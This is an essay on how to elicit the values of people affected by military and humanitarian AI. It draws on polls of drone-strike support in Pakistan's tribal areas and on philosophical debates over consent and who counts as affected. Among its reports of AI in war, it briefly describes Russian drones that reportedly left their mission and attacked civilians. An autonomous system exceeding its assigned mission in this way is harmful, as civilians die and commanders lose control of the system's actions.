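# Eliciting the values of affected populations when AI systems act in conflict zones

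## What does it mean to elicit the values of people in a conflict zone?

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what matters to people so that a decision or an AI system can take account of it. Studies of American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan show how hard this is in a war. *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010), by the Washington think tank New America Foundation and the polling non-profit Terror Free Tomorrow, surveyed 1,000 residents of the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), where nearly all the strikes fell. About three quarters opposed the strikes. But when the political scientist Shah interviewed 147 people from North Waziristan, the most heavily struck district, 79 percent endorsed them (*Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here's Why*, 2016). Someone trying to respect the residents' wishes would reach opposite conclusions depending on which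 study they used.

The Pakistani case bears on how to learn what an affected population wants, meaning the people who live where a system acts and who experience its harms, risks or benefits. It is not evidence about how AI behaves, because people flew those aircraft remotely and decided when to fire. The case is useful for AI because armed forces and aid agencies now run AI systems in places much like FATA, where outsiders can seldom ask residents anything and residents have good reason to be careful with their answers.

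### The tribal areas and the drone campaign

FATA was a strip of land along the Afghan border, inhabited by Pashtuns and divided into seven districts called agencies and six smaller Frontier Regions. Pakistan governed it under the Frontier Crimes Regulation, a British colonial law of 1901. Article 247 of the constitution gave the federal executive sole jurisdiction there, and no act of parliament applied unless the president extended it. International Crisis Group's *Drones* (2013) reports that FATA had no judges, prosecutors or lawyers, that local officials had draconian powers, and that the authorities detained women and children under a rule of collective responsibility. A reform in 2011 let political parties operate and reduced the powers of arrest, but FATA had no proper courts to enforce it. That same year the president gave the army almost unchecked powers of indefinite detention.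 Residents who got into trouble for answering a stranger's question therefore had nowhere to appeal.

After the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters took refuge in the region. The Taliban killed hundreds of tribal leaders and others on mere suspicion of spying, Shah writes, and militants forced households to give up men to fight. In June 2012 a Taliban commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan until the drone strikes stopped, putting some 240,000 children at risk. The Pakistani army alternated between offensives and peace deals with some of the militant groups. Over a million people, almost a third of FATA's population, had to leave their homes in 2009. Another offensive, in June 2014, drove some 800,000 people out of North Waziristan, and Shah was able to reach them because they fled to neighbouring districts.

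The American campaign began on 16 June 2004, when a CIA missile killed the Taliban leader Nek Muhammad. Pakistan's military government said the missile was its own, but in 2013 Pervez Musharraf, who had led that government, admitted that he had secretly approved American strikes. The campaign peaked in 2010 with 128 strikes, and the usual estimate of the total is about 420 to 430. Most hit North Waziristan, South Waziristan and Kurram. In some strikes, the CIA targeted a particular person it had identified. In others, known as signature strikes, it fired on groups of men because their behaviour resembled that of militants. A resident could accept one practice and hate the other, but a question about "drone strikes" covers both.

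Soldiers and militants kept independent observers out of the three agencies where most of the drone strikes took place. Foreigners and Pakistanis from elsewhere faced strict travel limits. Even the casualty counts rest largely on press reports citing anonymous officials who had an interest in a high or low figure. International Crisis Group concluded that nobody could "gauge the real feelings of civilians" where drones operated. If that holds without qualification, the 2010 poll and Shah's interviews are equally worthless. On a milder reading, each captured the views of some residents and missed those of others, and it is possible to work out whose views each captured.

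In May 2018 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to merge FATA into the neighbouring province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. This ended the Article 247 regime and made it possible to extend ordinary courts to the area. The poll and the interviews predate the merger.

### How AI now acts in wars

AI has the gravest consequences when it is used to choose targets. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to propose physical targets and another called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, at one point as many as 37,000. Operators often checked only that the target was male and spent about 20 seconds doing so, according to reporting by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, summarised by Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that four digital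 tools the organisation documented in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Target selection relies on surveillance, which people may mind even when no strike follows. A journalist who had long reported from North Waziristan told Shah of the perception that the drones were "always watching us". In Ukraine, some drones now finish an attack without an operator. The Ukrainian Saker Scout can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and strike after losing its radio signal. Vision of Humanity also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission, formed a holding pattern and attacked vehicles and civilians.

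Other uses of AI are unrelated to killing. Aid agencies analyse data to decide how to move food and money, and in 2019 the World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, signed a five-year partnership for this with the American software company Palantir. The International Rescue Committee has piloted AI assistants for Signpost, its service that answers displaced people's questions, and residents with a phone can ask a commercial chatbot the same questions. United Nations mediators have used AI platforms to gather the views of hundreds of people at a time in Libya, Yemen and elsewhere. Residents might want a chatbot to tell them correctly which clinic is open and to keep no record of who asked. What they want from a targeting system is quite different, so an answer about one use does not apply to another.

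The 2026 war on Iran is the largest case so far. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that merges satellite imagery, radar and other data on one map, recommends targets and ranks courses of action for an officer to approve. They reportedly ran it together with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

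On the first day, 28 February, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT, an American television station. Nobody seriously disputes that the intelligence was out of date. Planners took the site for a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it.

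The software's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the targeting platform repeatedly alerted officials to re-verify old intelligence and they ignored the alerts for "expediency", which would mean the alerts themselves worked. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review names reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The accounts can be reconciled, since a staff that relies on a fast system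 and has fewer people to check it is also likely to click past alerts. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and without them nobody outside can say how much each cause contributed.

Surveying Minab's residents would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the error was factual and neither side in the dispute defends hitting a school. Residents' values bear on earlier choices, such as how old intelligence can be before a strike has to wait, how much danger to neighbours is acceptable in order to kill a commander, and whether a faster campaign justifies more mistakes. Somebody makes these choices when the system is built and staffed, usually without hearing from the people at risk. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools". Designers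 also cannot count on better technology to remove the need for these choices. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early American military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm.

### Belief, preference, value and consent

"What do residents think of the strikes?" runs together at least four things, and the surveys from FATA are useful for pulling them apart.

A survey answer may express a factual belief. In 2010, interviewers asked whether American drone attacks, for the most part, accurately killed militants. A person's answer to this question can be wrong, and good information should change it. But it doesn't show whether the person wants the strikes to continue.

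A preference ranks the available options, so it depends heavily on what those options are. When the same interviewers asked whether the Pakistani military should launch its own drone strikes in FATA or never use drones there, residents split almost evenly, 38 percent to 34. Shah notes that most locals prefer drones to the army's ground and air offensives, which do more damage to lives and property. Asking people whether they support or oppose American strikes doesn't specify an alternative, so each respondent supplies one. Someone who prefers drones to the army's offensives might sincerely tell one interviewer "support" while thinking of the army's shelling, and tell another "oppose" while thinking of peace.

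A value is what a person holds important, and it underlies their ranking. Few survey questions measure it. The closest in this literature comes from the Community Appraisal and Motivation Programme (CAMP), the Pakistani organisation that did the fieldwork for the 2010 poll. In CAMP's own surveys, people could answer that strikes are "sometimes justified, if properly targeted and excessive civilian casualties are avoided". To consider that answer, respondents had to set aside whether the strikes are accurate and decide whether accuracy would make them right. In the 2010 poll, people also rated the importance of local problems, and 60 percent called drone attacks very important, against 81 percent for lack of jobs. Those ratings measure priority, since a person who feared the drones and a person who relied on them could both have given the top rating.

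Consent is permission, and the 2010 questionnaire has no question about it. Such a question would have to be something like, "If your village could refuse these strikes, would you allow them?" A resident can approve of something without having authorised it, just as a tenant can like the new paint and still object that the landlord never asked. Consent also requires some knowledge of what is being agreed to and a real power to refuse. People in FATA had little of either under a secret programme that Musharraf had privately approved.

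These distinctions matter for the disagreement between the poll and the interviews. In the 2010 poll, 16 percent of respondents thought the strikes were accurate and 22 percent supported them. Among Shah's interviewees, 64 percent thought they were accurate and 79 percent supported them. These totals can't show that believing the strikes hit militants led people to support them, and people who welcome a policy tend to think well of its results. But the two groups could have valued much the same things and disagreed about whom the missiles were killing. This matters to a designer because opposition based on a belief that the strikes are inaccurate might soften if a system aimed better and could be shown to do so, while opposition to a foreign power killing people without trial would not. A question that only asks whether people support the strikes can't distinguish between the two.

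### Whom to ask, how to ask, how to combine

Every elicitation, from a village survey to an online consultation, requires someone to choose whom to ask, decide how to ask them, and combine the answers into one result. Each step introduces its own kind of error.

Survey researchers choose whom to ask by drawing a random sample, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The result will still be off a little by chance, and the margin of error covers only this chance error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,000, that is 3.1 percentage points, in line with the "+/- 3 percent" that New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow state for their poll.

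The margin of error leaves out coverage error, which arises when some of the population had no chance of selection. Local conditions in North and South Waziristan allowed the interviewers to sample only men, so the result excludes women there, and interviewing more men would not correct this. The margin of error also leaves out non-response, the failure to get an answer from people who were selected. Of 1,294 people contacted in 2010, 294 refused. Opposition among everyone contacted would have been between 58 percent, if all who refused supported the strikes, and 81 percent, if they all opposed them, so refusals alone could not have overturned the majority. Shah's interviewees are a convenience sample, made up of people who could be reached, so there is no margin of error to calculate. Shah says outright that they do not statistically represent the whole population.

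The way a question is asked can introduce measurement error, the gap between what people answer and what they think. Wording causes some of it, as the missing alternative in the support-or-oppose question shows. Fear causes more. Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold because one's real view is dangerous or unwelcome, and in FATA it could run in either direction. Residents feared the militants, who killed suspected spies, so they had a reason to condemn the drones. They also feared the army, and a researcher told International Crisis Group that opponents of the strikes often muted their criticism to avoid being labelled pro-Taliban. Researchers can correct for a known bias, but here even the direction is uncertain and may have differed from one village to the next. Indirect questioning is designed for such situations. It is a family of survey designs that estimate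 how common a view is without revealing any one person's answer.

Even if every resident answered honestly, somebody would still have to combine the answers. Aggregation is the rule for doing this, and giving each person an equal share is only one possible rule. In Lower Kurram, where Shia Muslims predominate, participants in CAMP's 2011 survey supported the strikes because they saw them as a check on the Sunni Taliban, and a regional total hides this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of a region's people live in the one district where the missiles fall, and that 80 percent of them favour the strikes, compared with 20 percent everywhere else. Accurate polls would find 26 percent in favour across the region and 80 percent in the district. Better sampling cannot settle which figure should guide the people who run the aircraft, because that depends on whether those who live under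 the missiles ought to count for more than those who live a valley away.

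## Why should affected people's views count, and what can they not authorise?

Whether the views of people living under missile fire should count for more than those of people in the next valley depends on the reason for consulting them. Residents know things that outsiders don't, the decision affects their interests, and it may be wrong to go ahead without their agreement. Each reason calls for a different question and sample, so a survey designed for one can be nearly useless for the others.

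### Knowledge, interests and agreement

A villager can tell whether a gathering of armed men is a militia or a wedding party. The philosopher Jonathan Parry counts such knowledge among the reasons to seek a population's consent to humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another country to protect people there. Parry notes in *Intervention and Consent* (2025) that local support is some evidence that the intervention will help. Someone who wants this knowledge should put factual questions to people chosen for what they have seen, and a dozen good informants can be more useful than a random sample of a thousand people. In Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), these were also the most dangerous questions to answer, because answering them could make an informant look like a spy.

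People can have interests in a conflict even if they know little about it. A woman who has never seen a strike and couldn't name a militant could still lose her house or her sons. Interviewers have to ask people what they would protect and what they would give up, and the sample has to represent everyone with something at stake. Gaps that hardly matter when collecting facts, such as the absence of women from the 2010 sample in North and South Waziristan, are serious when asking about priorities. Small children have interests too, and someone else has to answer on their behalf.

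Agreement is different again, because one person can't give it for another. Parry imagines Vicky, who is under attack and tells a passer-by not to defend her. Many people think the passer-by must hold back because it is her life, even if the passer-by judges the danger better than she does. To get agreement, interviewers would have to ask each person who would bear the consequences, "May we do this to you?" They could use a random sample to estimate how many people would refuse, but the respondents can't give permission for anyone else.

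Armies often seek consent for the less principled reason that a hostile population makes their work harder. Parry quotes a British peacekeeping manual that calls consent "necessary for any prospect of success". A force that seeks consent only for this reason can stop once it no longer needs the population's cooperation, and it needs less cooperation to operate aircraft than to patrol on foot.

### Who counts as affected?

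Democratic theorists have two main answers to who should have a say, and both also apply to surveys. Under one, the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Robert Goodin worked out the principle's implications in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi 2016) sets out the steps in the reasoning.

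Goodin argues that the principle can't refer to the people whom the actual decision affects, because the decision depends on who takes part, so nobody could list the participants until it had been made. The list must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, including outcomes of options that nobody has yet proposed, since setting the agenda affects people too. On this reasoning, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Goodin's one concession is to count only people whom a decision would probably affect, rather than everyone it possibly could, but that still leaves a vast electorate.

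Since no such vote will happen, Goodin suggests a limited world authority to hear outsiders' appeals or, failing that, international rules requiring states to compensate them. People in FATA had little prospect of either. In 2013 International Crisis Group was still urging Pakistan to create a compensation fund for civilians harmed by drones or the army.

The rival is the all-subjected principle. In one version, described by Andrić (2020) in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, people should have a say in a decision if and only if they are subject to it. This seems to give fewer people a say, but theorists disagree about what being subject to a decision means. It could mean having a legal duty to obey or being exposed to coercion.

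A villager in North Waziristan in 2010 was plainly affected by American missile strikes. Whether he was subject to them is harder to say, because nobody expected him to obey an American rule about missiles. If subjection means having a legal duty, he was not subject to them. Koenig-Archibugi reports this as an objection to the subjection principle: it leaves out people whom a state coerces without giving them any law to follow. Goodin raises a further problem in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024). Many states now claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, for planning terrorism, so on the legal reading the villager could demand a vote on American anti-terrorism statutes but have no say about the missiles. If subjection means exposure to coercion, he was subject to the strikes, for much the same reason that he was affected by them.

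A resident of Karachi lived far to the south of the strikes, but retaliation for them could still harm her. In February 2013 the Pakistani Taliban killed 24 people in an attack on a military checkpost outside FATA and called it retaliation for cooperation with the CIA. It was therefore possible, though perhaps not probable, that the strikes would affect her. She was also fully subject to Pakistani law. If subjection to a state's laws earns a say in its policies, she had a clear claim to influence whether her government permitted the strikes. The same principle perversely gives a weaker claim to the villager living under the strikes, because acts of parliament did not automatically apply in FATA.

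An American whom a plot from FATA might have killed also has a claim to a say, whether that claim depends on having a stake or on being bound by American law. But some 300 million Americans each face a minute risk, and if everyone had one vote, they would far outnumber the people of North Waziristan. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people get a say because their interests are at stake, it is far from obvious that everyone's say should be equal. Weighting groups by their exposure is one way to address this problem.

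The all-affected principle handles these cases better. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of it. The all-affected principle still needs to exclude some people, since a militant targeted by a strike has as much at stake as anyone. Parry points out that if everyone in a country has a say, a persecuting majority can veto the rescue of its victims. Such an exclusion is hard to apply in a questionnaire, because few respondents will tell a stranger that they belong to the Taliban.

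Koenig-Archibugi also offers a way to shorten the list of affected people. Early decisions narrow later ones, so fewer people have a stake in what remains. The decision whether to run an air campaign in FATA affected Pakistanis, Afghans and Americans. Once that is decided, the distance allowed between a missile strike and a house matters mostly to the people who live in such houses. Decisions about AI targeting systems can be divided in a similar way. Whether an army should have one is a question for a wide public, but the residents of a district have the strongest claim to influence how recent the intelligence must be before a strike there can go ahead.

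### Can people refuse protection?

If part of the case for the strikes is that they protected residents from the Taliban, it matters whether residents could refuse that protection. In *From Humanitarian Intervention to Assassination* (2008), Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman reject the rule that force needs the support of most of the people it protects. They imagine that the Confederacy had seceded and kept slavery, and that the North was considering an invasion to end it. Under the majority rule, the North could invade only if most enslaved people welcomed it. Altman and Wellman find that implausible. They doubt that any group has such "normative dominion over its members", a phrase that Bowen (2021) takes up in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, so on this view people may refuse rescue only for themselves.

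Other philosophers, including Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe, have dropped consent as a separate condition for intervention. They argue that one willing person is enough to justify a rescue, and that any large population will include one. It will also include small children, who can't validly refuse. They conclude that refusals never block an intervention that is otherwise just.

In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Parry (2017) agrees about majorities but argues in five steps that refusals can still stop a rescue.

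1. An attacker who threatens an innocent person loses the right not to be harmed in that person's defence. This removes an objection to killing the attacker but does not supply a reason to do it.
2. The main reason comes from the good that the killing does for the victim.
3. People control the use of their own good. Others may not use a person's body or property without permission, and in the same way they may not justify harming someone by citing a benefit that the beneficiary has refused.
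4. Killing an innocent bystander as a side effect is permissible only if it saves considerably more people. Parry uses five to one as an illustration.
5. Each valid refusal therefore takes one person off the total that could justify the bystander's death.

Suppose a rescue would save *n* people, *r* of them refuse it, and *b* bystanders would die. In a simplified form of the rule, the rescue is permissible only if at least one person is willing to be rescued and *n* − *r* ≥ 5*b*.

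In Parry's example, five people are in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. Four of them refuse help because they are committed to non-violence. A rescuer with a rifle may still shoot the attacker to save the fifth, since no bystander dies. If the rescuer has only a grenade, which would also kill a passer-by, they may not use it, because saving one willing person can't outweigh killing one bystander. If 100 people need saving and 60 refuse, leaving 40 who want help, the refusals rule out a rescue that kills ten bystanders but not one that kills two. A poll percentage alone therefore can't settle whether refusals should stop an operation.

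Much of the dispute is over whether people control the use of their own good. Seth Lazar objects that a life stays valuable whatever its owner says, which gives everyone a reason to protect it. Parry answers that a doctor may not force a blood transfusion on a patient who refuses it on religious grounds, even though that patient's life is just as valuable. Another possible objection is that the rescuer has a reason to prevent injustice, and that this reason doesn't belong to the victim. Parry doubts that this reason is weighty enough to justify killing. Suppose someone can stop only one of two falling rocks. The wind dislodged the first, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A murderer pushed the second, which will kill one person. Parry thinks it clear that the rescuer should stop the first rock because it would do more harm, even though stopping the second would prevent a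 murder.

The other people in the lift pose a harder problem. Suppose four people want rescue by grenade and one, Rafi, refuses. Rafi's refusal brings the total down to four, below the threshold, and everyone in the lift dies. If Rafi has a duty to help save the other four, the refusal may be void. Parry replies that nobody has a moral reason to make the killing of an innocent person permissible, so Rafi has no such duty. Anyone who thinks saving four lives is reason enough will reject Parry's reply and end up close to Altman and Wellman's view.

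Bowen defends refusal partly by arguing that people reasonably differ about risk. Under a tyrant who mostly leaves obedient subjects alone, one person may prefer a stable life without freedom, while a neighbour would accept a war that could destroy the town. Those who decline the war keep their right not to be exposed to its dangers, and soldiers should treat them like bystanders who gain nothing from it. In the inequality, these people no longer count on the left side, and the danger to them counts on the right.

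Bowen adds that soldiers may sometimes shift risk from themselves onto the people they protect, but only onto those who have consented. Remote weapons are an extreme case, since they shift nearly all the risk from their crews to the residents.

### Can a majority accept risk for a neighbour?

Suppose the 79 percent support in Shah's interviews held across a whole village. Would that authorise firing a missile that endangers a neighbour who objects?

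If only the person who holds a right can waive it, a majority cannot accept a danger on behalf of those who object. Parry holds that a bystander who willingly accepts a danger makes it easier to justify, because that danger then weighs less, but the acceptance covers only the person who gives it. If 100 neighbours each face a one percent chance of death, the expected toll is one death. If 79 of them accept the risk and their consent cancels their share completely, 0.21 of an expected death still counts against the strike. Under a rule that a strike must save five lives for each expected bystander death, it would then have to save about one life instead of five. Broad support can therefore change whether a strike is justified, even though the 21 who object keep the same claim they had before.

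However, nobody lives by a rule that lets every objector veto a risk. Towns build roads knowing that someone will die on them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The objector in the village is also in danger from the Taliban, and if the strikes lower her total risk, her veto would leave both her and her neighbours worse off. Bowen's cases also support overriding objections when the risk is trivial. If five people face paralysis and a rescue carries a minute chance of killing any of them, the two who want it can outweigh the three who do not. Parry also allows that bystanders who have a duty to bear some risk may have no claim to decide about it.

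This reply is strong when the risk is small, everyone shares it, and the gains go to the people who bear it. The drone campaign met those conditions poorly. Most of the missiles fell on three of the seven agencies, part of the benefit went to people in the United States, and residents had no way to see the rules or challenge a decision. Support of 79 percent would be evidence that many residents thought the exchange worthwhile, which should count in favour of the strikes, but it wouldn't show that the exchange was fair to the objector.

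### Reasons not to ask

Some people think it is a mistake to ask affected people for their views, because law and rights already settle the matter. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must obey these rules whatever a poll finds. Requiring explicit consent could also abandon people who can't speak for themselves. Cécile Fabre, whom Parry quotes, mentions very young children and victims in such hardship that they have no means of making themselves heard. An army might also cite a favourable poll to excuse a reckless strike.

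The law prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", which leaves armies with choices. An army might lawfully strike an enemy commander now, accepting two expected civilian deaths, or wait for a night when he travels alone and risk losing him. The people who might die have as good a claim as anyone to influence that choice. Their views can lead an army to use more restraint than the law requires, but they cannot authorise an attack that the law forbids.

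Another argument against asking affected people is that their governments speak for them. A state's consent is a standard legal basis for foreign forces on its soil, and nobody can hold a referendum before each operation. Parry describes Massimo Renzo's version of this argument, which has some appeal. In it, a self-governing community could declare in advance, by treaty, when outsiders may use force on its territory.

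Pakistan's assent to American drone strikes was very different. According to a leaked American cable cited by International Crisis Group, Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani said of the strikes in August 2008, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." In April 2012 the Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for an immediate end to the strikes. Pakistan kept clearing its airspace for the drones, which the Obama administration took as tacit consent, and by May 2013 had not formally complained to the United Nations Security Council.

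Voters can't hold a government to account for a decision that it denies having made, and FATA's residents had less power over their government than other Pakistanis did. Pakistan's assent didn't depend on their safety either. The army's support for the strikes waned in 2010, when the Americans began to target militant groups that were its allies or had signed peace deals with it. The legal philosopher Tesón argues that sovereignty has value only for the human ends it serves, and on that view a state that left residents without courts was in a poor position to waive their objections. Secret assent may have weakened Pakistan's own complaint about its territory, but not a villager's complaint about the danger. International Crisis Group points out that even with Pakistan's consent, the strikes had to spare civilians and keep harm proportionate.

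### The public conscience

The Martens clause in international law seems to give a reason for polling people, because it refers to public conscience. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the 1977 version, civilians and combatants whom no treaty protects are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted.

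Opponents of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, have cited surveys with majorities against such weapons as evidence of the public conscience. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in 2016 with two survey experiments on Americans. Opposition depended heavily on context, and people became more supportive when they feared that other countries or armed groups would develop the weapons. A view that changes so easily looks more like a passing opinion than a judgment of conscience. But the alternative is to rely on what diplomats and lawyers say the public conscience requires, which is hardly better evidence. A single poll deserves little weight, but a majority that held across countries, and after respondents had heard the opposing case, would deserve some.

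The clause also doesn't specify whose conscience counts. Surveys of Americans leave out the people exposed to the weapon, while a survey of FATA alone would turn a standard for humanity into a local one. The relevant public includes residents but isn't limited to them. Since the clause exists to extend protection, it would be strange to cite majority support for strikes as a reason to protect the minority less.

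### Wants that form without alternatives

Even when people answer freely and honestly, their answers may reflect what they have learned to do without. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to a lack of better options. Jon Elster's standard illustration is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

According to Shah, most residents preferred drones to the army's offensives. This preference need not be adaptive, because a person can accurately rank two bad options while wanting neither, and that ranking deserves respect as it stands. It would be adaptive if residents had stopped wanting anything else, such as police who arrest militants and courts that try them. That is a real possibility where hardly anyone living had known ordinary courts at home.

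Adaptation can also lead people to refuse help. Carla Bagnoli, whom Parry quotes, describes oppressed people who have absorbed their rulers' ideology and "see no cause for rescue". Parry imagines North Koreans who reject intervention because they believe the Kim family rules by divine right, and finds it implausible that their refusal could settle whether to intervene. Yet it is disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they are not competent to decide about their own lives.

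The diagnosis is easy to abuse. A critic of the strikes could dismiss supporters in FATA as people who had given up on a decent state, and a defender could dismiss opponents as people whom the militants had indoctrinated. People's answers alone don't justify either dismissal. Allen Buchanan proposes that outsiders first impose a ceasefire and separate the two sides, then ask people what they want under conditions in which they can speak freely. Parry worries that by then the intervention may already have achieved its aim. An interviewer could use a much simpler method and ask each person to choose among the options on offer, then ask what they would choose if the district also had a working court and a police station. Someone who supports strikes only in answer to the first question supports them as the least bad option available.

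## What did polls in Pakistan's tribal areas find, and why do they disagree?

At least five surveys asked residents of FATA about American drones between 2008 and 2017, though none asked them that pair of questions. Both supporters and opponents of the strikes can quote figures from these surveys. The surveys reached different people in different years, and they asked different questions. Some asked whether the strikes were accurate, some whether people supported them, and some whether they were ever justified. These differences in the questions explain much of the disagreement.

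### A survey that didn't ask about support

The earliest of the five came from the Aryana Institute for Regional Research and Advocacy (AIRRA), a think tank of researchers and political activists from north-west Pakistan. One of its members, the University of Oslo researcher Farhat Taj, published the results. *A survey of Drone Attacks in Pakistan* (Taj, 2010) reports that between November 2008 and January 2009, five teams of five researchers visited places that drones often hit: Wana and Ladda in South Waziristan, Miranshah and Razmak in North Waziristan, and Parachinar in Kurram. They handed out 650 questionnaires in Pashto, Urdu and English, and 550 people answered. The respondents worked in business, education, health and transport.

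Taj printed five questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. Fifty-two percent said yes to "Do you think the drones are accurate in their strikes?", and 60 percent thought the strikes damaged militant organisations. Fifty-five percent did not think the strikes brought fear and terror to ordinary people, and 58 percent did not think they had recently increased anti-American feeling in the area. Seventy percent wanted Pakistan's own military to carry out targeted strikes on militants.

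None of these questions measures support for the American strikes, since a respondent could think the strikes accurate and still oppose them. AIRRA's researchers also drew conclusions that their published questions can't justify, such as that a large majority of people in the Pashtun region want to integrate with the rest of Pakistan. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani daily, later described the survey as a lonely dissent from the official view that the strikes were harming the country.

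The survey's written form also favored people who could read, and 29 percent of respondents in the 2010 poll had never been to school. Even if AIRRA had drawn its 550 respondents at random, the margin of error would have been about four points, so a result of 52 to 48 would have been indistinguishable from an even split. But unlike later pollsters, AIRRA surveyed only areas where missiles were falling.

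### The 2010 poll and Taj's attack on it

The 2010 poll had a much more careful design. Twenty-two interviewers from the Pakistani organisation CAMP worked in 120 villages across all seven agencies between 30 June and 20 July. CAMP allotted villages to each agency in proportion to the agency's population in the 1998 census. In each village, interviewers began at set starting points and skipped three households after every completed interview. Men interviewed men and women interviewed women. The United States Institute of Peace, a think tank funded by Congress, paid for the work.

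The interviewers asked whether people "support or oppose United States military drone strikes by air inside FATA today". New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow report that 75.4 percent opposed them, 70.8 percent strongly and 4.6 percent somewhat. Another 21.5 percent supported them, split about evenly between strong and mild support. Because the survey allocated villages in proportion to population, a resident of an agency with hardly any strikes counted as much in the total as a resident of Miranshah.

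Taj, in *An unethical survey on FATA*, attacked the poll on three grounds, the first of which was displacement. Taj says that by the summer of 2010 army operations had emptied Upper Orakzai and the whole Mehsud area of South Waziristan, and had driven many people out of Bajaur, Mohmand, Khyber, Kurram and North Waziristan. The pollsters' own data support this complaint, since they list 197 Wazirs among the respondents but no Mehsuds, although some Mehsuds may have given the name of a smaller clan. The sampling plan relied on a twelve-year-old census, so it could not account for people who had fled since. The poll therefore probably missed the views of one of the main tribes in an agency that drones hit hard, but we can't tell from this how the missing people would have answered.

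Taj's second objection was that people were afraid to answer honestly. Militants controlled much of the area, and Taj wrote that an honest answer there could mean "instant beheading". If so, the objection also applies to AIRRA, whose teams handed out forms in Wana and Miranshah, in areas that Taj described as occupied by the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Fear of the Taliban might have pushed people to condemn the drones, which would make the favourable answers AIRRA received more believable. But residents also had reason to fear the army, so this doesn't settle whether those answers were honest.

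The third charge was that CAMP invented data. Taj reported hearing this from researchers, journalists and activists, but named none of them and gave no example. The pollsters say supervisors watched 54 percent of the interviews and checked another 28 percent in person afterwards. Such checks can catch an interviewer who makes up interviews. They can't rule out fabrication by the organisation that runs them, but an anonymous rumour is a weak reason to discard a thousand interviews.

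Taj also cited conversations with well over 2,000 people from FATA, held in person, by telephone or by email. A little under two thirds wanted the Americans to continue the strikes, because the Pakistani army was unable or unwilling to retake the territory. Of those Taj asked about sovereignty, more than two thirds said the strikes did not violate Pakistan's, because in their view the militants had already taken the land from Pakistan. Many laughed at the word "sovereignty". Taj added that people from the worst-hit parts of Waziristan became upset when the strikes paused.

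In these conversations people gave their reasons, which a poll with fixed answers does not record. But the conversations are weak evidence of how many people hold each view, even though Taj spoke to twice as many people as the pollsters did. Taj did not explain how the 2,000 were selected, and people who confide in a well-known critic of the Taliban may already agree with that critic. Taj also wrote that anyone who wins the trust of FATA's people will find that most of them welcome the strikes. No survey could refute this claim, because a defender can blame any contrary result on a lack of trust.

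### CAMP's own surveys

CAMP had been running its own polls in FATA since 2007. *Understanding FATA* (2009) covers 4,000 adults in the seven agencies and three of the Frontier Regions, and credits the British High Commission for its support. The 2011 round also had 4,000 respondents, half of them women, and included 18 focus groups (Shinwari 2012, *Understanding FATA*). When CAMP asked whether drone strikes were justified, 59 percent of respondents said "never" in 2010 and 63 percent did in 2011.

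The Express Tribune's *Drone strike survey* (2013) gives the same two figures. It reported that a British minister, Alistair Burt, had confirmed for the first time that the Foreign Office had polled people in the tribal areas about the CIA campaign. The Foreign Office polls were almost certainly CAMP's surveys, since the figures match and Britain had already paid for CAMP's 2009 survey.

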